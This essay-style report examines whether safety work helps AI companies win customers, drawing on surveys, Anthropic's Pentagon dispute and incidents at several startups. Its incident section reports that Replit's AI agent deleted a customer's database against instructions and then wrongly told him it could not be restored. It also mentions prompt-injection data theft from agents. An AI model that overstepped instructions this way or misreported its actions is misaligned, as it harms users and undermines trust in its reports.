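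These policies may not cover the losses the customer fears most. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model, including hallucination, because one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. The hospital's startup relies on an underlying model, so if a patient is hurt, the insurer could argue that the model's developer was to blame. Trout and colleagues admit that it is often impossible to tell whether this is true without proper technical records.

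Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI risks with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Hallucination was among the risks most often described as covered, but they relied on insurers' public statements, so an insurer might still refuse a claim under the actual policy. An agent that combines private data, outside content and the ability to send messages is vulnerable to data theft through hidden instructions, and removing one of the three is the only reliable protection they identify. A startup that does this gives up useful features, and they found that insurers don't currently appear to charge less for the safer agent.

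### How buyers rank security, price and performance

Surveys of what business buyers want from AI come mainly from investors. In May 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability when these companies chose models. One buyer said that all the models now performed well enough for most tasks, so price mattered much more.

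That comment is bad news for a startup that hopes to charge extra for being the most reliable. Buyers care about reliability until several sellers have enough of it, and then they compare prices. The same could happen with safety. Buyers' growing emphasis on security is more encouraging, but a company can meet that demand by protecting data without making its model behave any better.

In another survey by the same firm, 70% of buyers said speed of deployment was a top factor in dealing with AI suppliers, according to a16z. A startup that delays its product for more testing could lose these customers, unless the testing lets it pass their checks faster.

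#### Whether incumbents seem safer

In January 2026, a16z published *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey of senior executives at 100 of the world's largest companies. It found that 65% preferred established suppliers when they had the choice, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler procurement. Only trust has much to do with safety, and the published results don't report the three reasons separately. A hospital that already buys its email from Microsoft may choose Microsoft's AI assistant simply to avoid another contract.

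Tully and colleagues found almost the opposite when they looked at revenue. They estimate that startups earned 63% of what businesses spent on AI applications in 2025, up from 36% the year before. In finance and operations software, startups' share was 91%.

Both results can be true. The companies in the a16z survey all had at least $500 million in revenue and were not a random sample. Smaller customers may be more willing to buy from startups. Menlo's estimate also leaves out AI features that incumbents add to existing software, which makes the incumbents look smaller. Its market includes ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude for Work, so some of the "startup" revenue may belong to companies that are no longer small.

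But the gap may also exist because executives say they prefer a familiar supplier, then buy the better product. Wang, Kahl and Xu report that software developers' rating of Microsoft's Copilot fell by 48 points after they tried Cursor, a startup's coding tool. In the 2025 survey, the main reason for preferring companies built around AI was that they innovate faster.

Tully and colleagues say that established accounting companies face high demands for accuracy, which slows their AI products and leaves smaller customers to startups. This resembles Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, in which stricter standards hold incumbents back. Tully and colleagues' explanation is an investor's interpretation of a small market, and the startups may be just as accurate. If it is right, these startups benefited from their rivals' caution rather than their own.

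### An entry requirement or a head start

Safety may be a minimum requirement for winning business customers. A startup that fails the security review loses the sale, but passing only puts it level with the others that passed. Pierce says that most online software companies, data centres and managed service providers are asked for a SOC 2 report during sales, so having one can hardly set a company apart.

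Electrical goods went through something similar. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test equipment that might start fires. Trout and colleagues describe how its mark became an informal requirement for insurance and for sale in shops, though not a legal one at first. Manufacturers struggled without the mark. The standard made products safer, but so many manufacturers met it that careful companies gained no lasting edge.

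Alternatively, a startup might get ahead by being certified before its rivals and selling to hospitals and banks while those rivals are still doing the paperwork. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that certified AI systems could get better insurance terms, which would give businesses a reason to adopt sooner. Zeltser, who doesn't sell the certificate, is more cautious. He thinks the clearest reason to get it is that buyers ask for it, but adds that getting it early can help a seller build trust and steer the conversation about security.

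ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to insure its agents through AIUC-1 certification, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. It is the best-known early adopter, but it was already worth $11 billion, so it is a poor test of whether safety spending wins customers for young companies.

The figures on faster sales come from websites that give no source for them. *Why Your AI Section in Security Questionnaires Keeps Stalling Deals*, on attriedge.pages.dev, puts the delay from an unprepared AI section at two to three weeks per buyer. According to stateofai.pages.dev, customers who prepare their own AI questionnaire can cut the time to take on a supplier from 45 days to under two weeks. Neither site compares certified startups with similar uncertified ones.

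Even if the delay is real, avoiding it is worth little to a startup with small contracts. Suppose a certificate costs $50,000 a year in fees and staff time (again an invented figure), each customer pays $25,000 a year, and the startup keeps 70 cents of each dollar. Closing a sale three weeks earlier brings in about $1,000, so to cover the cost the startup would need either 50 faster sales a year or three customers who would otherwise have said no. With contracts worth $360,000, four faster sales or one extra customer would cover it. So the certificate makes most sense for a startup that sells to a few large, cautious buyers and is losing some of them because it has no certificate.

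A study that compared sales before and after certification would probably exaggerate the benefit. Startups that follow Zeltser's advice get certified when an interested buyer asks, so many would have grown anyway. A fairer test would compare certified startups with those that had equally interested buyers but were still waiting for their audit.

A head start could outlast the certificate's novelty if customers find it hard to leave. Wang, Xu and colleagues report that companies had become more reluctant to switch models because their instructions and safeguards for AI agents took so much work to build. If the same is true of the hospital's note-writing software, a startup that arrives six months before its rivals might keep the hospital as a customer for years. But the difficulty of switching would also protect an equally early startup with a faster product and a less careful model, provided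 it could pass the security review.

Demand for independent evidence may grow. In September 2026, the Gartner analyst Lauren Kornutick advised companies to add independent assessments to their procurement, according to TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026). If many companies follow that advice, startups that are already certified will find it easier to sell until their rivals get certified too.

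## Customer behaviour in the market and the case of Anthropic

Sales show what buyers chose, not just what they worried about in polls or asked for in purchasing rules. People who argue that safety wins customers most often cite Anthropic, which began as a group of safety researchers and went public in November 2026 at a value of more than a trillion dollars. Its size makes it a poor guide to what an ordinary startup can expect, but its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 gave consumers a rare chance to reward or punish AI companies for their principles.

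### From safety team to stock market

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough, though some former employees also mention personal conflicts. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, and the company had a safety team before it had a product.

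Anthropic's revenue was small at first and then grew extremely fast. *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) gives the figures up to June 2026 from the company's share filing. ChatGPT-6 wrote that analysis, but its figures are consistent with those in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, which also covers the third quarter.

| Period | Revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
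| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion |

Anthropic already had its safety team and mission in 2023, and it published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, but it earned only $41 million that year. Its 2025 revenue was more than 100 times as high, so something besides its focus on safety must have changed. A reputation for safety may take years to build, or it may help only once the product is good. Either way, it brought in little money during the company's first two years, about as long as many startups can survive without new funding.

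Anthropic could wait because investors paid for it. According to Mowshowitz, it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it.

Estimates of Anthropic's share of the business market often come from its investor Menlo Ventures, which benefits if the company looks dominant. Revenue is a more reliable measure. By mid-2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, according to Hetzscholdt.

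### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic describes its legal structure on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility." The company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. This structure is harder to reverse than a policy on a website, so it is a better signal of the company's commitment to safety, but few people choosing a coding tool are likely to know about it.

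Anthropic warns in the same filing that its positions on safety could lose it business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, quotes the company's statement that these positions and its political engagement "could subject us to heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action." Anthropic mentions the risk of investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble getting visas for its staff. It still expects to keep speaking out on AI policy.

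Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends, and could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (The News International, 2026) describes a similar warning about the company's partners.

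These warnings show that a business customer may see a supplier's principles as a risk. A bank that depends on Claude, for example, doesn't want to lose it because of a dispute between Anthropic and the government. The warnings aren't forecasts, though, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. If its managers believed safety was the main reason customers bought Claude, they would have good reason to tell investors how much they spend on it. They may have worried that investors would see this spending only as an expense.

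### The weekend when people deleted ChatGPT

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February it lost its contract. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*.

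Economists call this kind of event a natural experiment. The public image of two companies changed suddenly, while their products stayed almost the same, so any change in customers' behaviour over the next few days probably came from the news. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives the most detailed figures, which come from the market research firm Sensor Tower.

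On Saturday, American deletions of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, to about four times Friday's number. American downloads of Claude rose 37% on Friday and a further 51% on Saturday, to about twice Thursday's number.

Such percentages can make a small change look large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 million Americans have ChatGPT on their phones and 50,000 delete it on an ordinary day. A 295% rise would bring deletions to 197,500 that day, or 0.4% of users. Lee also found that deletions averaged three times their usual level from 28 February to 3 March. In the example, that adds up to 400,000 extra deletions, or 0.8% of users.

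The number of active users changed much less than the number of deletions. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but they were only 2% below the previous week, so much of the fall was probably the normal weekend dip. Lee also reports that visits to ChatGPT's website were down 17% on the week, but this compares a Sunday with a Monday. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose 3% on the Monday after the deal. Claude's rose 10%, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large, so Claude's gain equalled less than 0.2% of that audience.

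Still, some people spent money as well as complaining. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose 28% on Friday and 25% on Saturday, or 60% over the two days. Higher demand for chatbots in general doesn't fully explain this, since American downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose only 9% day over day, though that was above its usual 2%.

#### How long the shift lasted

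By 9 March ChatGPT was back at the top of Apple's App Store. TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs. OpenAI app store war* (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, concluded that the news had driven Claude's surge and that consumers hadn't changed their habits. As evidence, it compared Claude's peak of about a million downloads a day with ChatGPT's 55 million in a month. But 55 million a month is about two million a day, so Claude briefly reached about half of ChatGPT's rate.

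App Store rankings also measure new downloads, not continued use. The analytics firm Apptopia estimates each chatbot's share of the people who use a leading chatbot app in the United States on a given day. In its monthly briefs, starting with *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) in March, Claude's share kept growing after the news had faded.

| 2026 | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% |
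| February | about 4% | 42% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% |

Apptopia's June brief put Claude at about 17%. Claude's growth later slowed or stopped, judging by the September brief, which ranked Meta AI second with 17.7%, though that brief compared more apps.

ChatGPT's share was falling long before the dispute. It dropped from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, an average of 2.5 percentage points a month, then fell 3.3 points in March and 0.6 in April. The dispute therefore seems to have reduced ChatGPT's share by about a point beyond its existing decline, even though Claude gained six points in March alone.

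People who want to reward a company can do so without leaving its rival, and many of Claude's new users probably kept ChatGPT as well. In January, 58.3% of Claude's mobile users also used ChatGPT, and the share had risen by May. Apptopia concludes that Claude was not taking consumers from ChatGPT.

#### How much of the gain came from the dispute

Apptopia credited Claude's rise in February largely to product improvements and campaigns encouraging people to install the app. Claude ranked 124th in the App Store on 28 January and, helped by a Super Bowl advertisement, had gained roughly 100 places by 22 February, before the dispute peaked. The share of users who stopped using the app in a month also fell, from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February.

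But climbing the last 20 places in a ranking usually takes far more downloads than climbing the first 100. Apptopia also wrote its explanation before it had the figures for March, when the number of people using Claude each day rose 167%. In its April brief, Apptopia's analyst said the rise looked like "a step function, not a trend line". The timing suggests that the dispute caused a good part of the jump. But the dispute can't explain all of the growth in April and May, when most people had stopped talking about the Pentagon.

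#### What customers were rewarding

The weekend is weaker evidence about safety than it first appears. According to Axios, the Pentagon had agreed to limits in OpenAI's deal similar to those Anthropic wanted. Customers who switched were responding more to how each company had behaved than to a difference in safeguards.

Customers may also have been responding to President Trump, who had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company". Some people who wanted to leave ChatGPT mentioned that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a group that supports Trump. Others may simply have heard of Claude for the first time. Any company would probably gain users if a president whom half the country disliked attacked it publicly.

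A startup can't plan for this kind of publicity. If a company with twelve employees turns down a contract because the customer might misuse its product, no newspaper will report it, and the company loses the money without gaining the attention.

### What the refusal cost

Some marketers saw the refusal as a bargain. The trade publication Digiday suggested in *In graphic detail* that the $200 million Anthropic gave up might be the best marketing spending in Silicon Valley for years. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the contract was worth up to $200 million. At $20 a month, about 833,000 new subscribers would bring in that much in a year, before the cost of serving them.

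The contract itself mattered little to a company of Anthropic's size, which earned $200 million in less than two days in the second quarter of 2026. A startup that refused a contract worth the same share of its revenue would be turning down a few hundred dollars. Founders who have to choose between their principles and their largest customer can't learn much from Anthropic's example.

The government's response could cost Anthropic far more. Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. According to Semafor's *Downloads of Anthropic's Claude surge after Pentagon spat* (2026), the designation bars anyone who does business with the American military from doing business with Anthropic.

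Anthropic challenged the decision in court. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company and ruled that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The panel's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

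So far the damage doesn't show in Anthropic's revenue, which more than doubled in the quarter after the designation, but revenue might have grown faster without the dispute. Published figures would not show the loss of a defence contractor that quietly chose another supplier in March.

### Other reasons for Anthropic's growth

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, so consumer behaviour explains little of it. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) attributes the company's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on business customers. Daniela Amodei's argument that cautious businesses want safe models fits this explanation, but a company could also focus on businesses because they pay more and cancel less often.

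Product quality probably mattered more. Claude's coding ability was winning business customers before the dispute, and Axios credits a series of product launches for companies' rapid adoption of Claude in early 2026.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter but by only 45% in the third. Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed mainly because customers disliked several new versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's structure and mission were the same in both quarters. If this explanation is right, customers' purchases depended heavily on which company had the better model at the time.

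The test is rough because other factors could also have slowed growth. Companies may use less AI in summer, and growth of 144% in three months would have been hard to repeat. A researcher at Anthropic also resigned publicly over safety in September, but that was too late in the quarter to explain much of the slowdown.

Low prices may have helped as well. An internal analysis by Cursor, which sells a competing coding tool, found that a customer paying $200 a month for Claude Code could use $5,000 worth of computing, up from $2,000, according to TBPN Digest. Few customers can be using that much, since Anthropic made an operating profit of 8% in the second quarter. But heavy users had a good reason to choose Claude that was unrelated to trust.

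Anthropic's focus on safety could still have helped it succeed through hiring rather than customer trust. Its mission attracted researchers who cared about AI risk, and some of them built the models that customers now pay for. This route is open mainly to companies that need scarce researchers and can offer them work on important safety problems. A startup that sells accounting software would find it hard to recruit people this way.

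### The missing comparison group

Anthropic's success cannot show that safety helps, because people hear much less about safety-focused companies that failed, which is an example of survivorship bias. Suppose ten well-funded AI developers had started with a strong focus on safety and 40 had not, and one in ten of each group became very large. There would be one large safety-focused company and four other large companies. Supporters would cite the first as proof that safety helps, although focusing on safety had not changed any company's chances.

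A fair comparison would start with companies that began training their own models at about the same time as Anthropic, with equally experienced founders and similar early funding. Researchers would sort them by how much they spent on safety in their first two years, before anyone knew which would succeed. They would then compare customers and revenue at the same age and count the companies that closed or sold themselves cheaply.

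There are too few young AI developers to show clearly whether spending on safety wins customers. Suppose a study compared five careful developers with five others, and four of the careful ones succeeded but only one of the others did. Even if safety had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the careful group about one time in ten. Application startups are much more numerous, so they would be better to study, and the results would be more useful to most founders.

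### Whether Anthropic's promises are still believable

In the same week as the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic dropped a firm pledge to pause training more powerful models under certain conditions, according to Digiday. Anthropic describes the change as an update to reflect its current understanding of AI. A spokeswoman said it was unrelated to the Pentagon negotiations and would help the company compete, because the government was leaving each company to decide on its own safeguards.

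Anthropic's decision to drop a safety pledge weakens the claim that safety gives a company an edge. If the pledge had attracted enough customers to pay for itself, dropping it would not have helped Anthropic compete. Buyers also have less reason to believe a company's next pledge after it has dropped a costly one.

Consumers didn't seem to mind the change, and they downloaded Claude in record numbers that same weekend. They may not have heard about it, or they may have cared more about the argument over weapons and surveillance. A startup could conclude that customers reward principles they can understand from a headline but ignore technical commitments, even those that do more to prevent harm.

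People who follow AI safety closely did mind. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", whose signers included Judea Pearl and Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web. The organisers cited the decision to drop the pause pledge and accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

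According to Nolan, Anthropic replied that it wants AI companies to compete on safety and wants to prove that a careful developer can also do well in business. It also said it remained true to its original vision.

The statement did not put investors off, at least at first. Trading began the next day, and Anthropic ended the day worth about $1.76 trillion. The sale of shares raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company's value later fell closer to $1 trillion, but shares in many AI companies were falling that month.

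Anthropic's customers and critics can both be reasonable, because they are judging different risks. The critics fear that its future models will endanger everyone, while a customer such as a hospital wants to know whether the current model will invent a diagnosis. A company may handle one risk well and the other badly, and only the risk that concerns the customer has much to do with sales.

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay went further than Mowshowitz had expected a month earlier, after reading in the filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

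A delay is more believable than a promise because the company has already given something up. The sacrifice may be small, though. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic also had plenty of cash and could keep selling its existing models and doing smaller-scale research while it waited. A six-week halt would cost the startup with $3 million nearly 8% of its cash. The same delay is therefore stronger evidence of a poor company's principles than of a rich one's, but the poor company is less likely to survive it.

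### Buyers who choose cheaper models

Other market evidence suggests that many companies choose AI mainly on price and performance. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives reported that American companies were adopting Chinese models whose weights anyone can download and run on their own computers. The companies chose these models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. The Record lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as examples in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs call the trend a security risk and want to keep such models out of federal contract work.

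Their report is about national security, and they may want the problem to look large. But there were signs of the same trend earlier in the year. Axios reported that in February the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers choose between many models, was from the Chinese company MiniMax, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was fifth. OpenRouter ranks models by usage, not revenue, so a cheap model can come first and still earn less than Claude.

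Cost was becoming more important to large companies too. In June, as Anthropic began the process of going public, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that American businesses were experiencing "AI sticker shock". Sam Altman called their concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far.

A company that chooses a Chinese model may still care about safety. If it runs the model on its own computers, it doesn't have to send customers' data to the developer, so its security team might even prefer this to using Claude. A company might also use a cheap model for low-risk tasks, such as sorting product reviews, and pay more for a model it trusts to handle customers' money.

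Consumers have also rewarded less cautious companies. Grok, whose developer xAI does poorly in safety comparisons, increased its share of the chatbot app market from 1.6% to 15.2% in a year, according to Fortune (2026). Grok is built into the social network X, which probably explains much of its growth. But it could hardly have grown so quickly if a poor reputation for safety drove most consumers away.

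Cursor is the most relevant example for young companies because its maker was itself a successful application startup. Startups like it know more about AI than most buyers do. If they choose a model for its price, a developer that spends heavily on safety can't count on them to pay for that safety work. Startups that do so also have to decide how much of the savings to spend on testing the model.

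## Press incidents and the survival of young AI companies

Safety work could pay for itself by preventing losses, even if it attracted no customers. In the reputation models, customers leave a seller once they learn that it has cut corners. Several AI companies have now had public failures, so we can check whether their customers left and whether the companies survived.

The table compares six young AI companies. Five were independent startups. General Motors owned most of the sixth, Cruise, so Cruise's survival depended on a wealthy parent company.

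| Company | Incident | Revenue or use before and after | Who acted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI: chatbot characters, founded in 2021, worth $1 billion in 2023 | A child's death led to a lawsuit in 2024 | About $400,000 a month in app sales before the suit; another estimate puts all its sales at $30 million a year | Families and state attorneys general | Bankrupt since October 2026 |
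| Replika: companion chatbot, launched in 2017 | Weak age checks and unlawful use of personal data | No reliable figures | Italy's data protection regulator | €5 million fine in 2025, under appeal |
| Clearview AI: face search, raised $30 million in 2021 | Collected billions of photos without consent | Searches doubled from one million | Regulators and courts in several countries | Sells mainly to American police |
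| Replit: software-building tool, founded in 2016 | Its AI agent deleted a customer's database in July 2025 | $150 million a year in September 2025; $525 million in April 2026 | The customer, who complained in public | Worth $9 billion in March 2026 |
| Lovable: software-building tool, launched in November 2024 | Exposed users' code, chats and personal data in early 2026 | About $200 million a year in summer 2025; $600 million in September 2026 | Security researchers | Worth $13.3 billion in August 2026 |
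| Cruise: robotaxis, founded in 2013 | A car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 | Driverless rides stopped within weeks | California's regulators, then General Motors | General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 |

Two of the six have failed, but in neither case did customers simply read the bad news and leave.

### Lawsuits and running costs at Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play celebrities, cartoon figures and invented people. Its two founders left Google in 2021 after Google refused to release a chatbot they had developed, according to Fortune (2026). Like the newcomer in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, they entered the market by taking a risk that the incumbent avoided.

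In 2024 a family sued Character.AI over a child's suicide, alleging that its chatbots had drawn him into an exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Several states then began to investigate, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Kentucky's Attorney General sued in January 2026, alleging that Character.AI had no parental controls and filtered content inadequately. A startup can build parental controls and adequate content filters before it releases a product.

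Character.AI added its strictest safeguard about a year after the family sued. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It settled with several families in January 2026 and filed for bankruptcy on 12 October that year, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

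It is hard to say how much the scandal contributed to Character.ai's bankruptcy. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application in which the company put its high costs first and possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators second. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company admitted its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems.

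Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* estimates that Character.AI has about 20 million monthly users but only $30 million in recurring revenue, or $1.50 per user per year. The company and its suppliers reported a billion queries a day, which works out to less than a hundredth of a cent in revenue per query. Better safeguards would not have closed this gap between usage and revenue, and removing teenagers from open-ended chats probably made it harder to close.

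Little evidence suggests that users left in large numbers after the lawsuit. Appfigures' *How Big is Character AI, the Companion App That's Getting Sued* (2024) estimates that the mobile app had just over 40,000 paying users in September 2024, the month before the suit became news. Downloads had already fallen that month, when schools reopened. Sacra's revenue estimate covers more than the mobile app, so comparing it with Appfigures' estimate can't show whether sales grew, but neither estimate suggests a collapse. The company still had more than 21 million American accounts when it went bankrupt, though many may have been inactive.

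Character.AI's safety record also affected what buyers would pay for it. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to meet nine conditions, including effective age checks and the removal of characters posing as doctors or lawyers (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. The opening bid was $10 million, 1% of the company's value in 2023 (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Disney had separately agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's technology and other intellectual property. The prices were low mostly because the company loses money, but a buyer would also have to pay for safeguards that the company had put off.

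Google rehired the founders in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal, two months before the first lawsuit over a death. Klein and Leffler's argument that the threat of future losses keeps sellers honest is much weaker if the people who run a startup can leave before the losses occur.

OpenAI faces similar lawsuits, according to Fortune, and has far more money to fight or settle them. So the same kind of harm may seriously threaten a startup but be only an expense for an incumbent.

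### Regulators who shrink a startup's market

Clearview AI sells software that compares a photo of a stranger with billions of faces collected from the internet. It has had years of bad publicity, but most of its customers have stayed. By March 2023 it had run about a million searches. Biometric Update, a trade publication, later reported a claim by the company's chief executive that the number had doubled.

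Askell and colleagues describe this problem of harm to people who aren't customers. A police department that finds a suspect is satisfied with Clearview's product, even though the people in the database never chose to do business with the company.

Regulators and courts cut Clearview off from many possible customers. In 2022 it settled a case with the American Civil Liberties Union by agreeing not to sell most private companies access to its database for five years, according to The Record. Biometric Update's *Regulatory dust settles around Clearview, leaving one big facial recognition market* describes how such decisions left it with one main market, American law enforcement. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million ($33.7 million) in 2024 and warned that companies working with it could face large fines too, according to Fortune's *Facial recognition firm Clearview fined €30.5 million*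 (2024). The fine was larger than Clearview's last funding round, though regulators may struggle to collect from a company with no local business.

*An AI startup that doesn't have enough cash to settle* (Foody, 2024) reports that Clearview did not have enough cash to settle a privacy lawsuit in Illinois, so it offered the victims a share of the company's value. The agreed share was 23%, worth an estimated $51.75 million, according to Biometric Update. That implies a company value of $225 million, compared with investors' valuation of $130 million in 2021.

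The settlement gave the victims a stake in Clearview's success. Their payout would have grown if the company sold more face searches, so the lawyers who designed the deal tried not to damage the business. In July 2026 an appeals court cancelled the settlement because it favoured people from certain states, according to MLex's *Clearview AI settlement in US privacy case vacated on appeal* (2026). Clearview therefore still faces the claim.

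Investors may have been more cautious than customers. When Biometric Update reported on Clearview's new co-chief executives, who wanted more federal contracts, the company had not sold shares since 2021. It had considered borrowing and was planning another funding round. Its legal problems could explain the gap, but the company may also have grown slowly or not needed the money.

Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, is a milder case. Italy's Data Protection Authority suspended it in February 2023 over risks to children and later found that it lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data and had no effective age checks, according to PYMNTS. The authority fined Replika's owner, Luka, €5 million. The authority's *AI* (2025) notes that an appeal was pending and announces a new investigation into how Luka trains its model.

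Luka was still operating more than two years after the suspension. An app that sells around the world can survive losing one country, and the fine came long after the conduct. A founder with 18 months of cash might reasonably expect to have raised more money, sold the company or gone out of business before a similar fine arrived.

### Customers who stayed with Replit and Lovable

Replit and Lovable let people build software by describing what they want to an AI, which is called vibe coding. Both had failures that harmed their own customers, so their cases are a better test of whether customers punish a careless seller.

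In July 2025 Replit's AI agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a well-known investor who was trying the product. He had told it to make no changes. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically keep customers' live data apart from the copies the agent works on, and would add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

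Two months later, Replit raised money at a $3 billion valuation, with $150 million in annualised revenue, according to daily.dev's *Replit snags $9B valuation 6 months after hitting $3B*. Investors valued it at $9 billion in March 2026, and Asplund (2026) estimates in *Replit passes $500M/year* that its annualised revenue had reached $525 million by April. If Replit lost any customers because of the incident, it gained many times more.

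Lovable's failure lasted longer. Its servers did not properly check who was requesting data, so people could see data from other users' projects. Someone reported the flaw through Lovable's bug-reporting programme, but the company closed the report without passing it on and left the flaw open for 48 days, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. According to The Stack, Lovable said it had once deliberately made chats in public projects visible, stopped in December 2025 and made them visible again by mistake in February.

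In May, Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported that the security company Red Access had found websites built with Lovable that imitated Bank of America, FedEx and other brands to steal personal information. Lovable said it had begun to remove them.

Lovable's annual revenue was $500 million in June, according to Stan (2026), in *Lovable*, and $600 million in September, according to Constantin (2026), in *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'*. It had been about $200 million the previous summer. Growth slowed from roughly 9% a month before June to 5% afterwards, though Lovable added a little under $30 million a month in both periods. These are the company's own rounded figures, so they could hide a modest loss of customers, but not a mass departure.

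Investors were not put off either. In August they valued Lovable at $13.3 billion, twice its value in December, according to Reuters' *Vibe-coding startup Lovable raises $400 million at $13.3 billion valuation* (2026). They may have cared about security and concluded that Lovable could now afford to fix its security problems.

#### Why customers may have stayed

Customers could undo much of the damage. Lemkin got his data back, and a Lovable user whose password had leaked could change it. The families who sued Character.AI could not undo the harm in the same way.

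Customers may also have thought that competing products were no safer. The Next Web reports that between 40% and 62% of code written by AI contains security flaws. Lovable and Replit compete closely, so each could have won customers from the other's mistakes, but both grew too quickly for any such movement to be visible.

The people who chose these products weren't always the ones who worry about security. Lovable's co-founder Fabian Hedin said in Amsterdam that two thirds of the Fortune 500 used Lovable, often because employees had found it themselves. Their companies then came to Lovable with thousands of apps and asked for help controlling access to data. A company is less likely to reject a product in a security review if its employees already depend on it.

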